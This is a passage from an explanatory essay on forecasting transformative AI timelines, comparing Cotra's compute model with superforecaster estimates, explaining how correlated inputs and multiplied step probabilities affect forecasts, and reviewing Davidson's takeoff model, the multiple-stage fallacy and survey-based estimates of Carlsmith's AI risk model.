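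Being able to afford the compute doesn't mean that anyone has built the system, either. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes Cotra's advice on reading her results. For the first few years, she expected the model's probabilities to be too high, because data, testing or regulation could hold developers up. For the long run, she expected them to be too low, because someone might find a different route to TAI. For 10 to 50 years ahead, she couldn't tell which effect was larger, so she used the result as a rough estimate. The year 2070 is at the end of that period, and the median of 2090 is beyond it.

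Most of the gap probably comes from superforecasters rejecting the model, including its training requirement. If they accepted the 35% and thought TAI could arrive only after the compute became affordable, their 3.75% implies about a one in nine chance that affordable compute would have led to TAI by 2070. For the experts, who gave 16% in the survey and 65% through the Direct Approach, the chance would be one in four.

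But the survey may not be the best record of what the superforecasters believed. Unlike the tournament, it offered no reward for accuracy and involved no discussion. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, and 74.8% by 2100, close to the 20% and 60% from Cotra's model. They also gave 2060 as the median date for an AI that passes four tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to catch it out. Hadshar cautions that the questions define advanced AI too differently for firm conclusions. Still, a modeller who used the Bostrom question to measure the superforecasters' beliefs would have reported little or no gap.

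The 35% is clearly not the superforecasters' own forecast, and Hadshar repeatedly warns against reading either model's results that way. The comparison doesn't show whether the model or the survey answer is closer to the truth, and it can't separate doubts about the training requirement from doubts about rapid economic growth. It would have helped to ask forecasters how likely TAI would be by 2070 if a company could afford Cotra's median requirement by 2060. An answer of 10% would amount to rejecting the model, while a forecaster who answered 80% would have to explain the 3.75%.

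### The forecasts against later data

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the questions resolved by mid-2025 gives results for AI benchmarks but not for these three questions, so the best check is against the growth rates of recent years, most of them from Epoch AI. In the same units as the forecasts, these are:

| | Cotra | Superforecasters | Recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute price halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years |
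| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 0.6 years |
| Compute needed for a fixed result halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 0.6 years |

All the forecasts have been too slow so far. Cotra was closer on hardware and spending, and the superforecasters were closer on algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithmic progress is 3.5-fold a year, rather than the threefold used here. Using that estimate would make both forecasts look slightly worse.

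The superforecasters' 2024 forecast for the cost of the largest training run was probably too low even before the tournament closed in October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 cost about $50 million in August 2022, which is already more than the superforecasters predicted for the end of 2024. Its estimate for the largest run in 2023 is $61 million. If costs grew from there at the recent rate of 3.5-fold a year, they would reach about $210 million in 2024, six times the superforecasters' figure for that year, and $750 million in 2025, three-quarters of Cotra's figure for that year.

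Grok 4, from 2025, is a rough check that doesn't depend on this trend. Training it took 5×10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $710 million at the superforecasters' price for compute and $130 million at Cotra's. Even the lower figure is nearly four times $35 million.

Cotra's forecasts for the years before 2025 were less accurate than her forecast for 2025 itself. She had thought it quite likely that somebody would complete a $20 million training run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and the estimate for GPT-4 two years later is below $80 million. She expected the most expensive runs to be secret, so outsiders can't be sure she was wrong. In 2022, after technology shares fell, she became less confident that a $1 billion run would happen by 2025, but the boom that followed brought spending close to her original forecast.

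Forecasts of the price of compute are harder to score, because two Epoch AI figures support opposite conclusions. By 2023, one estimate of FLOP per dollar had already passed both Cotra's forecast for 2025 and the superforecasters' 90% range for 2024. But Epoch AI's Direct Approach model uses 4×10^17 FLOP per dollar for 2023, which Epoch AI describes as in line with what large training runs achieved. At the recent growth rate of 1.49-fold a year, that becomes 6×10^17 in 2024, close to the superforecasters' forecast of 7×10^17.

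The precision of the arithmetic may explain much of this. Our World in Data (2026) points out that its chart of computing power per dollar shows theoretical peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic, and that modern training usually uses faster, less precise calculations. The chart also leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. A question about "the price of compute" that doesn't specify these points can't be scored fairly.

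Comparing growth in training compute avoids the problem, because counting operations doesn't require a price. The superforecasters' hardware and spending rates together imply that training compute grows 1.3-fold a year, and Cotra's imply 1.7-fold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that it has actually grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010.

However, these were long-range forecasts, and a few years of growth can't prove an average to 2050 wrong. The superforecasters' 4.1 years could still prove right if chip prices fall more slowly from now on. Their spending forecast is less likely to. If the estimate of $750 million for 2025 is roughly right, the largest run already costs more than twice what they expected in 2050, so they could be right only if spending fell and stayed down for decades.

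## What changes when uncertain inputs are correlated?

Cotra and the superforecasters have so far underestimated the growth rates of all three inputs: hardware, spending and algorithms. This could be bad luck, since a forecaster who is equally likely to err in either direction on three independent quantities will err in the same direction on all three a quarter of the time. But the errors could also have a common cause, such as the boom in AI investment. In that case, a simulation that draws each rate independently gives too narrow a range of dates.

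Two uncertain quantities are correlated when learning that one is higher than expected would make the forecaster raise or lower the estimate of the other. A correlation of 1 means that they always rise and fall together, 0 means that they have no tendency to move together or in opposite directions, and −1 means that one always falls as the other rises. A forecasting model needs the correlation between the forecaster's possible errors, which past data may not show. For example, even if chip prices and training budgets have fluctuated independently from year to year, one mistaken belief about the AI business could make the long-range forecasts of both wrong.

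### The variance of a sum

The growth of effective compute in the toy model is a sum of three rates. The uncertainty of a sum depends on the variance (the standard deviation squared) of each part and on the correlations between the parts. If the standard deviations are σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃, and ρ₁₂ is the correlation between the first two quantities, then

variance of the sum = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + 2ρ₁₂σ₁σ₂ + 2ρ₁₃σ₁σ₃ + 2ρ₂₃σ₂σ₃

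Each product ρσσ is a covariance. When the quantities are independent, the covariances are zero and only the first three terms remain.

Suppose the gap is exactly 6 OOM and each growth rate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 OOM a year. The middle values are still 0.15, 0.40 and 0.35, which add up to 0.9. If every pair of rates has the same correlation ρ, the variance of total growth is 0.03 + 0.06ρ. At a correlation of 0.5 this is 0.06, so the standard deviation is about 0.245. The 5th percentile of total growth is 1.645 standard deviations below the middle value, which is 0.9 − 0.403, or about 0.5 OOM a year. Dividing 6 by the unrounded figure gives a wait of 12.1 years.

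| Correlation between each pair | Standard deviation of total growth | 5th to 95th percentile of the wait | Chance of more than ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.11 | 5.6 to 8.3 years | 0.3% |
| 0 | 0.17 | 5.1 to 9.8 years | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 4.6 to 12.1 years | 11% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 4.3 to 14.8 years | 16% |

The median wait is 6.7 years in every row, because half the runs still have growth above 0.9 and half below. Correlation only changes how far from 0.9 they go. (This depends on the toy model's simplicity. In a model with spending caps, or with AI that speeds up its own development, correlation can move the median too.)

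Raising the correlation from 0 to 1 moves the late end of the forecast range five years later, but the early end only nine months earlier. The 5th percentile of growth falls by 0.21 OOM a year and the 95th rises by the same amount. However, the time to reach the threshold is the remaining gap divided by growth, so the same change in growth has a larger effect when growth is slow. At a correlation of 1, growth is zero or negative in about one run in 740, and those runs never reach the threshold.

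Correlation also affects how likely an "aggressive" or "conservative" scenario is when it combines several extreme inputs. The superforecasters' most aggressive inputs to Cotra's model, for example, combined three extreme percentiles. Setting all three rates in the toy model to their 95th percentiles gives growth of 1.39 OOM a year and a wait of 4.3 years. If the rates are perfectly correlated, one run in 20 is at least that fast, which matches the 5% chance of each rate being that high, but if they are independent, only about one run in 450 is.

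A correlation between two very uncertain inputs deserves more attention than an equally strong one between two inputs that are known precisely, because covariance is proportional to both standard deviations. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.05 for hardware, 0.2 for spending and 0.1 for algorithms. A correlation of 0.5 between spending and algorithms then adds 0.02 to the variance, four times as much as the same correlation between hardware and algorithms.

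### Linking the gap to growth

The gap is uncertain too, and it may be connected with growth. Give it a bell curve around 6 OOM with a standard deviation of 1.5. The wait is shorter than *t* years when the gap is smaller than *t* times the growth rate, or in other words when (gap − *t* × growth) is negative. That difference also follows a bell curve, and its variance is

σ_gap² + *t*²σ_growth² − 2*t*ρσ_gapσ_growth

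The covariance now has a minus sign, so a positive correlation reduces the uncertainty, because large gaps tend to come with fast growth and their effects partly cancel. If large gaps tend to come with slow growth instead, their effects add up and the uncertainty increases.

| Correlation among the growth rates | Correlation of the gap with total growth | 5th to 95th percentile of the wait |
|---|---|---|
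| 0 | 0.5 | 4.3 to 9.6 years |
| 0 | 0 | 3.7 to 11.1 years |
| 0 | −0.5 | 3.3 to 12.5 years |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 to 15.2 years |

The median is again 6.7 years in every row. In the last row, both kinds of correlation widen the range from seven years to 12.

A negative correlation between gap and growth seems more likely than a positive one. Davidson argues that a low training requirement makes it easier to increase AI investment quickly, because investment starts from a lower base. Growth also tends to slow over time. He estimated that human investment alone would raise the effective compute of the largest training run by about 0.7 OOM a year at first, and by 0.4 once developers could no longer use a rising share of the world's AI chips for one run. A small gap might close before this slowdown, but part of a large one would have to be closed at the slower rate.

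### Which way the links run

The main reason to expect the three growth rates to be positively correlated is that they all depend on the same investment. Enthusiastic investors fund bigger training runs, more chip research and more algorithm researchers, so a boom would raise all three rates and a crash would lower them. Davidson's fit to past data implies that FLOP per dollar doubles about five times for each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research, and that software efficiency doubles about 1.25 times for each doubling of cumulative software spending. If cumulative hardware research spending grew by 10% a year instead of 5%, FLOP per dollar would grow by about 50% a year instead of 25%.

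A forecaster's general outlook has a similar effect. Someone who underestimates how useful AI will be is likely to underestimate both investment in it and the resulting progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that both compute and algorithms have advanced faster than Davidson's model and a later Epoch AI model predicted. This is consistent with a shared error, but it covers much the same years as the missed forecasts by Cotra and the superforecasters, so it adds little independent evidence.

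Hardware progress and spending growth could also be negatively correlated. A company that wants a training run of a fixed size spends less when compute gets cheaper, so faster hardware progress would slow its spending growth without changing the size of the run. A company with a fixed budget would spend the same regardless of price, and one that finds larger projects worthwhile at the lower price would spend more. The sign of the correlation therefore depends on how much more compute developers want as its price falls.

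Several tournament teams expected cheaper compute to hold spending down. In the reasons Hadshar quotes, one team predicted that after 2030 falling compute costs, better pre-trained models and better algorithms would offset the growing size of AI systems, so that costs would plateau or even fall. Another suggested that companies might be reaching diminishing returns, so that falling hardware costs would mostly offset their desire for bigger models. These teams had linked spending to both price and efficiency, but the organisers asked about the three inputs in separate questions, so the resulting percentiles don't record the link. The most aggressive case in Cotra's model then paired the cheapest compute with the highest spending, the opposite of what these teams expected.

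Recent experience favours the positive link, since spending on training has grown 3.5-fold a year while compute was getting cheaper. That is only one period, and a saturated market could behave differently. A modeller might reasonably choose a correlation of −0.3 between hardware and spending, 0.5 between spending and algorithms, and 0.3 between hardware and algorithms. If all three standard deviations are 0.1, the correlations affect the range only through their sum. Here the sum is 0.5, which gives a range of 4.9 to 10.5 years when the gap is fixed at 6 OOM. This is only slightly wider than the range for independent rates, so independence can be a tolerable approximation when correlations of opposite sign roughly cancel, though the modeller should check that they do.

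### Asking experts about dependence

Few experts could say whether the correlation between chip progress and spending is 0.3 or 0.6. A facilitator can ask easier questions and calculate the correlation from the answers.

One way is to ask for percentiles under a condition. Suppose the expert's median for hardware growth is 0.15 OOM a year and the median for spending growth is 0.40, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The facilitator says, "Imagine you learn that spending will grow by 0.50 a year. What is your median for hardware now?" If both quantities follow bell curves, the new median is

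0.15 + ρ × (0.1 ÷ 0.1) × (0.50 − 0.40)

An answer of 0.20 therefore implies a correlation of 0.5, 0.15 implies no correlation, and 0.12 implies −0.3. The facilitator can repeat the question with a low value for spending to see whether the link is equally strong in both directions.

The expert can also estimate the chance that both quantities turn out above their medians. It is 25% if they are independent and 50% if they are perfectly correlated. For two bell curves, a probability *p* corresponds to a correlation of sin(2π(*p* − 0.25)), with the angle in radians:

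| Chance that both are above their medians | Implied correlation |
|---|---|
| 20% | −0.31 |
| 25% | 0 |
| 30% | 0.31 |
| 33.3% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 0.81 |

An expert who wavers between 30% and 40% for the chance that both inputs are above their medians could mean either a weak correlation or a very strong one, so it helps to ask both kinds of question and have the expert reconcile the answers. For example, an expert who raised the hardware median from 0.15 to 0.20 should put that chance at about a third.

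Asking experts about every pair of inputs soon becomes impractical. Three inputs form three pairs, the eight inputs in Kwa's model form 28, and the 33 in the AI Futures Model form 528. The correlations must also be consistent with one another. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. If three quantities all have the same correlation with one another, it can't be below −0.5, the point at which the variance of the toy model's total growth reaches zero. Experts who judge each pair separately can easily break such rules without noticing.

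A shared driver avoids both problems. The facilitator asks what could push several inputs in the same direction and how each would respond. Suppose the expert thinks investors are equally likely to stay keen on AI or to lose interest. Keen investors would raise each growth rate in the toy model by 0.07 OOM a year, and uninterested ones would lower it by 0.07. In either case, each rate also varies with a standard deviation of 0.07 because of factors that affect it alone. The two sources contribute equally to the variance, so each rate has a total standard deviation of about 0.1 and each pair has a correlation of 0.5.

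The wait then has a 5th to 95th percentile range of 4.7 to 11.2 years, slightly narrower than the 4.6 to 12.1 in the earlier table. The ranges can differ even though the correlations are the same, because a correlation measures how strongly two quantities are linked overall but not the full pattern of the link. The shared driver also makes the experts' discussion more concrete, because they can argue about how likely investors are to lose interest and notice later if it happens.

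### Putting the answers into a simulation

An ordinary Monte Carlo simulation draws each input independently, so the modeller has to add the correlation without changing the distributions the experts gave.

The usual solution is to set the correlation between the inputs' ranks. Suppose the computer has drawn 10,000 values for hardware growth and 10,000 for spending growth. It keeps all the values but changes which ones appear together in a run. If it pairs the highest hardware value with the highest spending value, and so on down the ranks, the rank correlation is 1. Pairing them at random gives a correlation of about 0, and matching the ranks only loosely gives one in between. Vose Software's *Rank order correlation and correlation matrices*, a guide for risk analysts, credits this technique to Iman and Conover (1982). The technique preserves the shape of each distribution, works with any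 type of distribution and can handle many inputs at once, with their correlations set out in a matrix.

Rank correlations are especially convenient for AI forecasts because many of the inputs span several orders of magnitude. The ordinary correlation between a training requirement and a growth rate changes if the modeller measures the requirement in orders of magnitude instead of FLOP. The rank correlation stays the same because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the values. When both inputs follow bell curves, the two correlations are almost equal. For example, an ordinary correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.48.

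A Gaussian copula can also correlate the inputs. A copula is a rule for how the percentiles of several quantities are related, whatever their individual distributions. For each run, the computer draws correlated values from bell curves, converts each into a percentile, and looks up that percentile in the input's own distribution. For example, if the draws for hardware and the training requirement are at the 80th and 35th percentiles, the run uses the 80th percentile of one expert's distribution for hardware and the 35th percentile of another's for the requirement.

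The Gaussian copula has a weakness at the extremes. With a correlation of 0.5, the link between two inputs fades as the outcomes become rarer:

| One input is in its lowest | Chance that the other is equally low |
|---|---|
| 5% | 24% |
| 1% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

Many real inputs are more strongly linked in extreme conditions than in normal ones. Chip progress and training budgets may have little to do with each other in normal years, but a financial crash or a war over Taiwan could cut both sharply. A Gaussian copula set to match the weak link in normal years will then greatly understate the chance of a joint collapse. The usual form of Iman and Conover's method has the same weakness because it pairs values in nearly the same way.

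A modeller can use a copula with stronger links at the extremes, such as a t copula, whose degrees of freedom control how strong those links are. With four degrees of freedom and the same correlation, the chance in the table stays above about 25%, however rare the outcome. But someone has to choose the degrees of freedom, and there are hardly any data on joint collapses in AI. Adding a crash as a shared driver, with its own probability, is easier to explain. The choice of method makes little difference to a median or an 80% range, so a modeller who needs only those can use the Gaussian copula.

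### What Davidson's simulation assumes

Davidson's simulation of AI takeoff includes correlations between its inputs. His report describes three of them as the most important:

| Linked inputs | Strength | Davidson's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of investment in different areas of AI | Strong | Fast growth in one area makes fast growth in others more likely |
| Training requirement for AGI, and the gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do them all | Medium | If AGI needs an expensive kind of training, AI that does 20% of tasks probably needs much less |
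| Training requirement for AGI, and growth of investment | Medium | With a lower requirement, investment starts from a lower base and can grow faster |

According to the code instructions for Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, the user sets rank correlations between "buckets", presumably groups of related inputs, on one tab of a spreadsheet. Grouping the inputs greatly reduces the number of pairs to judge.

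Kokotajlo also linked the requirement to the gap when he tried out the model. He wanted to lower the training requirement from Davidson's best guess of 10^36 FLOP to 3×10^29, and he suggested reducing the gap from 4 OOM to 2 because a smaller requirement probably means a smaller gap. Keeping the gap at 4 OOM would be hard to justify, because AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks would then need only 3×10^25 FLOP of effective compute, and Davidson thought that even 10^27 would not be enough. Reducing the gap to 2 OOM raises that figure to 3×10^27.

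Davidson also gave his best guess of the gap for each of three requirements, the kind of conditional judgement a facilitator would ask for. His guesses were 3 OOM for a requirement of about 10^33 FLOP, 4 OOM for 10^36, and 6 OOM for 10^39. On average, the gap grows by half an OOM for each additional OOM in the requirement.

This correlation makes the length of the takeoff more uncertain but the date of AGI less uncertain. The length is more uncertain because a high requirement comes with a wide gap, which takes a long time to cross. The date is less uncertain because the wide gap also offsets part of the delay that a high requirement tends to cause. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* explains that, for a given AGI requirement, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner, because weaker AI systems have more time to speed up research. Whether a correlation is cautious or bold therefore depends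 on which result the modeller is considering.

In a footnote to the version published by Open Philanthropy, Davidson writes that he probably overestimated the correlations, which makes extreme outcomes too common, but that his sampling method has the opposite effect. For every input except the training requirement, the simulation draws half the values between a conservative figure and his best guess, and half between his best guess and an aggressive figure, so no value falls outside that range. According to Epoch AI's instructions for the code, however, the conservative and aggressive figures are 5th and 95th percentiles, which would put a tenth of the draws outside them. The footnote is probably the better guide to the published results, because Davidson wrote it to accompany them, but anyone rerunning the simulation should check which method the code uses.

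### Correlations that the model produces

Some inputs become linked in Davidson's simulation even without an entry in the correlation table. He discards runs that imply AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research and development, and redraws all the inputs except the training requirement. (Cotra's distribution for the requirement already allows for the fact that AI has not yet transformed the economy, so redrawing the requirement would count that evidence twice.)

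A small example shows how this creates a correlation. Suppose the requirement could be 10^28, 10^32 or 10^36 FLOP, and the gap is equally likely to be 2, 4, 6 or 8 OOM whatever the requirement. The largest training run so far is 3×10^24 FLOP, the figure Davidson used, and it clearly hasn't produced AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. The simulation must therefore discard any combination in which such an AI would need less than that:

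| Requirement | Gaps that remain possible | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10^28 FLOP | 2 | 2 OOM |
| 10^32 FLOP | 2, 4, 6 | 4 OOM |
| 10^36 FLOP | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 OOM |

The two inputs started out independent, but once the impossible runs are removed, a high requirement goes with a wide gap. In the real simulation, redrawing lowered the median gap from 4 OOM to 3.3 OOM, which shortened the median takeoff by about a year.

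The model's results can also be correlated with each other. In Davidson's simulation, early AGI usually comes with a fast takeoff. One reason is that a low requirement leaves room only for a small gap. Another is that if AGI is easy to develop, developers are still using a small share of the world's AI chips for their largest run when takeoff begins, so they can raise that share quickly. Davidson estimated that the share had room to grow by 3 to 4 OOM when he wrote, but would have room for only 1 to 2 OOM by 2030. In his calculation without automation, crossing a gap of 2 OOM takes two to three years but crossing one of 4 OOM takes about eight, because raising the share covers much of the smaller gap.

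He reran the simulation with a lower distribution for the training requirement, and both results moved in the same direction:

| | Median requirement of about 10^36 FLOP | Median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Median year in which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks | 2043 | 2034 |
| Median length of takeoff | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 90th percentile of takeoff length | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

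Across all the runs, early AGI goes with a fast takeoff, even though a faster takeoff goes with later AGI when the requirement is fixed. This happens because the requirement varies so much between runs that its effect on the two results outweighs that of the gap.

An expert might say that hardware progress, software progress and spending growth will all speed up together because AI will help with research and make the economy grow. In the toy model, which has no such feedback, this is a good reason for a positive correlation. Davidson's model already calculates AI's effect on all three, so entering a correlation for the same reason would count that effect twice. The facilitator needs to ask why the expert expects two inputs to move together, and enter only the part of the correlation that the equations leave out.

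### Untested correlations

It is less clear whether the inputs to the AI Futures Model are correlated. In its overview of the December 2025 version, the AI Futures Project explains that it runs Monte Carlo simulations with different input values, but not whether it draws those values independently. The model's structure connects some of its results through AI's contribution to research, but that doesn't settle whether, for example, a simulation with rapid growth in compute is also more likely to be one in which new ideas are easy to find.

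Adjusting results by hand can also lose the correlation between them. Lifland moved his median date for the automated coder to mid-2032 and raised his probability that superintelligence follows within a year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. He gave separate reasons for the two adjustments. The adjusted numbers don't show whether he thinks a quick transition is more likely if the automated coder arrives early, which would matter to someone planning for the worst case.

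No published run of Davidson's model seems to test how much its correlations matter. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lists four analyses: the main simulation, one with lower training requirements, a comparison of scenarios, and an analysis of which inputs are most important. It doesn't describe any of them as varying the correlations, and the analysis of inputs can't measure the correlations' effect because it changes only one input at a time. When inputs are strongly correlated, changing one alone also tests combinations that the modeller considers unlikely, such as a very low training requirement with a gap of four orders of magnitude.

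Davidson suspects he made the correlations too strong, but he doesn't estimate how much they widened the range of takeoff lengths. A simple test would be to copy the spreadsheet, set every correlation to zero and rerun the 10,000 simulations, then repeat this with half of Davidson's values.

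## What happens when the probabilities of successive steps are multiplied?

To forecast whether an event will happen at all, a forecaster can list the steps that must succeed first and multiply their probabilities. Connections between the steps matter even more here than they did for growth rates. In the toy model, correlation widened the range of dates without changing the median, but connected steps can make the final probability ten times as high.

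The chain rule of probability shows what to multiply. For three steps, A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

P(B given A) is a conditional probability, the chance of B if A happens. P(B) is unconditional, the chance of B whether or not A happens. Multiplying P(A) by P(B given A) always gives the probability that both happen, but a forecaster who uses P(B) instead can trust the answer only if A and B are independent.

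Suppose an outcome needs five steps and each has an unconditional chance of 50%. If they are independent, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or 3%. Now suppose the world is equally likely to be favourable, so that each step has a 90% chance, or unfavourable, so that each has a 10% chance. Every step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all five is

½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%

The chain rule gives the same answer if the forecaster learns from each success. Once the first step has succeeded, there is a 90% chance that the world is favourable, so the chance that the second step succeeds is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

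| Step | Unconditional chance | Chance if all earlier steps succeeded | Chance that all steps so far succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% | 41% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 37% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% | 33% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% | 30% |

An expert who gives an unconditional 50% for each of five steps has told the modeller very little about the chance that all five succeed. That chance could be as high as 50%, if the steps always succeed or fail together, or as low as zero, if two of them exclude each other.

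The same thing can happen in models where disaster requires several layers of protection to fail. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that if we have no idea how likely each layer is to fail, the probability of disaster is higher than it first seems, because of the relationships between the layers.

### A forecast of less than 1%

The best-known forecast of this kind for AI is by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy and used the contest's demanding definition of AGI, roughly AI that can do nearly all human work at human cost or less. They listed ten steps, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded:

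| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't cause too long a delay | 70% | 0.7% |
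| Problems caused by AI itself don't | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% | 0.4% |

The last five figures are the chances that such events either won't happen or won't delay AGI past 2043. For example, the forecasters put the chance of a severe depression at about 10% over 20 years, but assumed that some depressions wouldn't delay AGI that long. Without these five steps, the result would still be only 1.1%.

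The step on running cost lowers the product most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based its probability on a wide-ranging estimate of how much computing would match a human brain. Sanders later said he could easily be persuaded to lower the estimate somewhat, and that lowering it by one or two orders of magnitude would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the step's probability. The final product would then be between 0.65% and 0.9%.

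The 46% for chips and power shows that they did use conditional probabilities. Sanders said their unconditional forecast for chip production would have been much lower, because progress toward AGI would itself bring in money for factories.

Some readers doubted that the conditioning went far enough. One argued that if AI could already do a fifth of all tasks, a severe depression should be much less likely than history suggests, and building chip factories should be easier. Sanders replied that AGI can't help build the factories needed to create it. He had allowed for help from weaker AI, but he expected it to speed up work about as much as better software tools already do. He also thought cheap labour would soon run into other limits, such as the number of chips available for experiments.

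Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five bell curves is above its mean by finding the chance that all five are above their own means. That gives 1 in 32, but the correct answer is 1 in 2. Sanders answered that he and Allyn-Feuer had multiplied conditional probabilities. Christiano replied that this didn't help, and he was right about his example. In the toy model, if hardware, spending and algorithms are independent, all three grow faster than their medians in only one run in eight, and multiplying conditional probabilities gives the same figure. But total growth is above its median in half the runs, including some where fast progress in one input makes up for slow progress in another.

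The ten steps in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast can compensate for one another. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, and Christiano thought a sufficiently capable AI could do physical work with existing robot bodies. The forecast allowed for some of this by averaging over a wide range of computing needs, but its list of steps left out events that might bring AGI sooner. One reader thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make AGI by 2043 more likely, while the forecast included wars only as a possible delay.

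The forecasters asked critics to supply their own ten probabilities. Christiano couldn't, because he didn't know exactly what the steps meant. For instance, he wasn't sure how good "cheap, quality robots" would have to be if that depends on how good the AI is.

Another objection is that multiplying the probabilities of ten steps almost guarantees a low answer. If each step has a 90% chance, the product is only 35%, and at 80% it is 11%. Sanders replied that none of the individual forecasts was extreme, and that the product was small because so much was uncertain. He argued that anyone who thinks AGI by 2043 is likely has to be confident about every step. This is a fair reply if every step is necessary, but Christiano's main point was that many of them aren't.

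Sanders eventually suggested that their biggest disagreement was about how quickly AI would improve itself, and Christiano agreed. That speed affects most of the ten steps, although none of them is about it.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and reasoning, has called this kind of argument the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each.

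By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* accepts that 2% may have been a reasonable forecast in 2015. The more likely mistake was to think that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have at most an even chance of passing each of the others. As in the five-step example, the early successes were evidence about underlying conditions that also affected the later stages.

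Silver certainly knew about conditional probabilities, but Arbital suggests that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one. They also tend to choose probabilities near the middle, so somebody who wants an event to look unlikely can keep adding stages. And they forget that there may be several ways to reach the goal. For example, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the party convention fight that was supposed to be the sixth.

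People who have learned to distrust their own confidence may be especially prone to this error. The markets' 75% was roughly equivalent to an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Both numbers could have seemed rash without a market to support them. Yudkowsky advised against using the method at all.

His other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman on cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman had listed everything that could go wrong and concluded that it was unlikely to work. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman pointed out that his probabilities were conditional and that he had tried to imagine each stage properly. For example, he thought it unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a society able to scan it would probably have very cheap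 computers. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided before calculating what probability would persuade him to sign up.

Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough, which is a reason to take such forecasts less seriously. The first version of his list also had so many "other" categories that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure. But he thought the method was generally useful because it makes people consider conditions they would otherwise neglect, which helps them avoid the over-optimism common in planning. Businesses use it to predict how many people will complete each step towards a purchase, and he said it works much better than guessing the final figure.

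A business can measure the share of customers who pass each step, though, whereas forecasters have no large set of attempts at AGI to measure. Two disputed examples are also weak evidence of how often the method fails.

Experts can just as easily make the opposite mistake and arrive at a probability that is too high. Someone who lists five independent routes to an outcome and gives each a 20% chance of working gets a 67% chance that at least one will. A facilitator can guard against both mistakes by asking the expert for the overall probability before going through the steps. If the two answers are far apart, either the expert hasn't conditioned properly or the list leaves something out.

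### Survey answers in Carlsmith's model

Multiplying a chain of probabilities can also give misleading results when different people supply the numbers. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published a six-step model of the risk that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The steps include the invention of sufficiently capable systems, strong incentives to build them, the difficulty of aligning them with human intentions, and their success in gaining power. Carlsmith's own probabilities multiply to about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to about 10%.

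In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates asked what happens when the calculation includes people's uncertainty about each step. Under his online name, Froolow, he surveyed readers of three websites where people often discuss AI risk. He dropped the 2070 deadline from the questions and separated AI that is out of control from AI that people misuse. He got 42 responses, 14 of them from people who considered themselves experts to some degree.

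A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the six answers. It did this 5,000 times. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used the same method in 2018 to estimate the chance that humanity is alone in the universe.

About half the runs gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% of them gave a risk of 50% or more. One low answer is enough to make the whole product small. For example, four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% give 1.3%, and the product stays at 1.3% even if the answer for the last step is 100%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and gave 1.6% as the best single figure.

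That figure is the geometric mean of the odds across the runs. The arithmetic mean was about 9.7%, six times as high. A small example shows how much depends on the choice of average, and on picking the answers separately. Suppose there are only two steps, and for each one half the respondents say 10% and half say 90%:

| How the answers are paired | Products | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
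|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1%, 9%, 9%, 81% | 25% | 13% |
| Same people give the low answer both times | 1%, 81% | 41% | 17% |

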